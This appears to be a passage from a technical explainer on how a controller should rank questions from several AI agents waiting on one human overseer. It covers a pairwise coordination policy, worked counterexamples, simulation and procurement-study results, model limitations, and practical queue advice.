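A simple way to choose among several waiting questions is to score each one from the state of its own task and have the overseer answer the one with the highest score. Something similar works well for people who supervise robots. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that sometimes get stuck and need a human operator. Its method gives each robot a priority number, the Whittle index, calculated from that robot's own state. In simulations, the method came close to the best possible allocation and remained practical for large teams.

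Wang and colleagues prove that no such score can always be right when agents can also search. Their counterexample has three tasks, which we can imagine as office work:

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A: a checkout page, held up by a question about coupons | 4 | 75% |
| B: a sales report, which needs a time zone | 1 | 10% |
| C: a newsletter, which needs the overseer's choice of topic | 0.5 | 0% |

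The overseer is always available, a search costs 0.01, and a question costs 0.10 including the answer. None of the agents has other work, and a second search never helps. Suppose first that only A and B are waiting:

- Answer A while B's agent searches: 5 + 0.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10.
- Answer B while A's agent searches: 5 + 0.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135.

The 5 is one period of delay for both tasks, the 0.11 pays for a question and a search, and the last term is the expected cost of answering the other question later. A should go first, by a small margin. Now add C:

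- Answer A while B's agent searches: 5.5 + 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 7.65.
- Answer B while A's agent searches: 5.5 + 0.11 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36.

B should now go first, although A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find its fact without help, which leaves the overseer free for C in the next period. If the overseer answers A first, B and C will most likely both still be waiting. A score based on each task alone can't put A first in the first queue and B first in the second, because it ranks A and B the same way in both.

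This kind of reversal is rare. Wang and colleagues compared 3,942 random sets of three similar tasks. Adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of the sets and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. Scoring items separately, if done well, would probably do little harm in a short queue.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

Exact planning soon becomes impractical here too, so the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) estimates the future cost from problems small enough to solve exactly, namely each task alone and each pair of tasks sharing the overseer. Let V(*i*) be the lowest expected cost of task *i* alone and V(*i*, *j*) that of two tasks together. The price of sharing is

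price(*i*, *j*) = V(*i*, *j*) − V(*i*) − V(*j*),

and the estimate for the whole queue is the sum of all the V(*i*) plus the prices of all the pairs.

Suppose three agents have finished their other work and can't find the facts they need by searching. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for the first agent's task, 2 for the second's and 1 for the third's. The overseer is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. Ignoring any penalty for the questions themselves, the tasks would add 8, 4 and 2 if each had its own overseer, or 14 in total. With one shared overseer, the less urgent task in each pair waits two extra periods, which adds 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and brings the estimate to 22. The estimate is exact in this example, because answering in order of urgency gives 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 22.

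In every period, PCP compares combinations of three choices: which question to send, which one the overseer should answer if available, and which agents should search. It adds each combination's immediate cost to the estimated cost of the situations that may follow, then carries out the one with the lowest total. With the checkout, the report and the newsletter, one answer leaves at most two open questions. The estimate is exact for that many, and PCP correctly starts with the report.

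PCP is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their facts. When no further search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the lowest possible. While searches are still useful, Wang and colleagues can only bound the cost case by case, and it is not known whether a fixed limit exists.

Comparing questions only in pairs can miss a bottleneck. Suppose twelve equally urgent agents each have nine units of other work, and the overseer is always available. Any two questions can wait a long time without delaying either task, so the pairwise penalties are zero, and asking now looks no better than asking later. But the twelve questions can't all wait that long without delaying some tasks. A version of the policy that breaks ties by postponing questions scores 163, compared with an optimum of 114 (lower is better). PCP breaks ties in favour of answering a question now, which is the best policy in this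 case.

### Tests on simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 sets of three or four tasks, varying the amount of other work, the overseer's availability, and the cost and success rate of searching. They calculated the lowest possible cost for each set and compared several policies with it:

| Policy | Average excess cost | Worst case | PCP's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.9% | |
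| Same method without the prices of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% over the three simple rules are large, but the second row shows that most of the improvement doesn't come from coordination. A method that sensibly weighs searching against asking for each agent, but ignores how agents delay each other, comes within about 1% of the optimum on average. The simple rules are also weak baselines. Two never search, and the third makes each agent finish all its other work before it searches or asks, so the overseer can never answer while the agent is doing that work.

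Always asking the most urgent question did 6.3% worse than the optimum when the overseer was always available, but 60.1% worse when the overseer was available a quarter of the time. Coordination also matters more in long queues. In a separate simulation, accounting for the effects of sharing the overseer saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. With 48 tasks, it also spared the overseer about five answers, and each decision took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

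### The procurement study

In a second test, language-model agents did the work themselves, and a script played the overseer. Each agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that met an unstated limit on delivery time. It extracted the current quotes from a list that also included outdated ones, then calculated the total prices. A search gave it six documents, at most one of which contained the real limit. The others included drafts, superseded versions and a supplier's own recommendation. The records contained the limit 30% of the time, and when they did, a search found it 80% of the time.

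The table shows the average cost for a group of four purchases, with ten groups in each row:

| Overseer available | Cost of a search | PCP | Without prices of sharing | Always ask, most urgent first | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

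Taking other agents into account matters most in the bottom row. A first search succeeds 24% of the time. For an agent waiting alone, success saves an answer worth 0.5 and an average wait of four periods, so searching is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its penalty of 1.5. If a second agent also needs the overseer and neither has other work left, a successful search by the first also saves the four extra periods that one of them would have spent waiting for the other. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the agent should make it. In the study, PCP made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per group, while the uncoordinated version never searched and asked all four questions.

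PCP's average saving over the uncoordinated version in that row was 11.2%. With only ten groups, the savings varied widely (a standard deviation of 27 percentage points) because of chance differences in when the overseer was available. Simulating many more groups from the same model gave an average saving of 9.4%, so the advantage is not due to chance. The agents made no mistakes in any of the 640 supplier choices or in judging the documents, so errors did not distort the comparison, but real records are seldom so clearly labelled.

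### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that every answer and every successful search is correct. Overseers make mistakes, as the section on wrong answers explained, and records can be out of date. An agent that trusts an old purchase order may spare the overseer a question and then buy from the wrong supplier. The model can't account for that risk. It also leaves out the option of going ahead on a guess and redoing the work if the guess is wrong.

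PCP also needs estimates of how likely the records are to hold the fact, how good the search is and how often the overseer is available. Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates for 144 sets of four tasks. Its average excess cost rose only from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but one set's cost was 10.3% above the optimum when the availability estimate was 0.2 too low. In that test, the version without prices of sharing did slightly better than PCP, with an average excess cost of 0.53%. The simpler version may be safer when the overseer's availability is uncertain.

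Real overseers often sit down, answer several questions and then leave for an hour, whereas the model assumes they become available at random for one question at a time. When they work in sessions, questions should be ready before each session starts. The model also assumes that an answer takes the same effort whatever the overseer was doing before, but switching between a sales report and a piece of code takes extra effort.

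### Running the queue

A shared queue helps even without optimisation, because people overlook questions that are scattered across windows. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once and found that they missed agents that had stalled or needed input. They then built a tool with a dashboard showing which agents were waiting. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed work 63% faster with the tool and reported switching contexts less. The tool also helped them plan and kept logs of each agent's work, so these gains can't all be attributed to the dashboard. The developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents.

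The controller can rank the queue with a few rough estimates. If no waiting agent can find the fact it needs or has other work to do, and all the questions take equally long to answer, the most urgent question goes first. If answering times differ, the controller can use a standard scheduling rule, which is to divide the harm from delaying each task by the time its question takes to answer and start with the highest result. An agent with a good chance of finding its fact should search while it waits. A successful search also shortens the other agents' wait, and the controller should count that as part of the search's value. When searching takes almost no effort, the agent should usually check the records before the overseer gets to its question.

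An agent with other work to do should send its question as soon as it knows it will need the answer, then continue with that work. If it later finds the answer, the question should disappear from the overseer's list.

How to present the queue is less settled. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu et al., 2026) points out that grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent request, while giving one task priority makes the others easy to overlook. One reasonable compromise is to interrupt the overseer only when waiting until the next expected check-in would do more harm than the interruption. Suppose each period of delay does 4 units of harm and an interruption does 10. If the next check-in is expected in two periods, the question can wait, because the delay would do only 8 units of harm. If it is three periods away, the delay would do 12, so the controller should interrupt.
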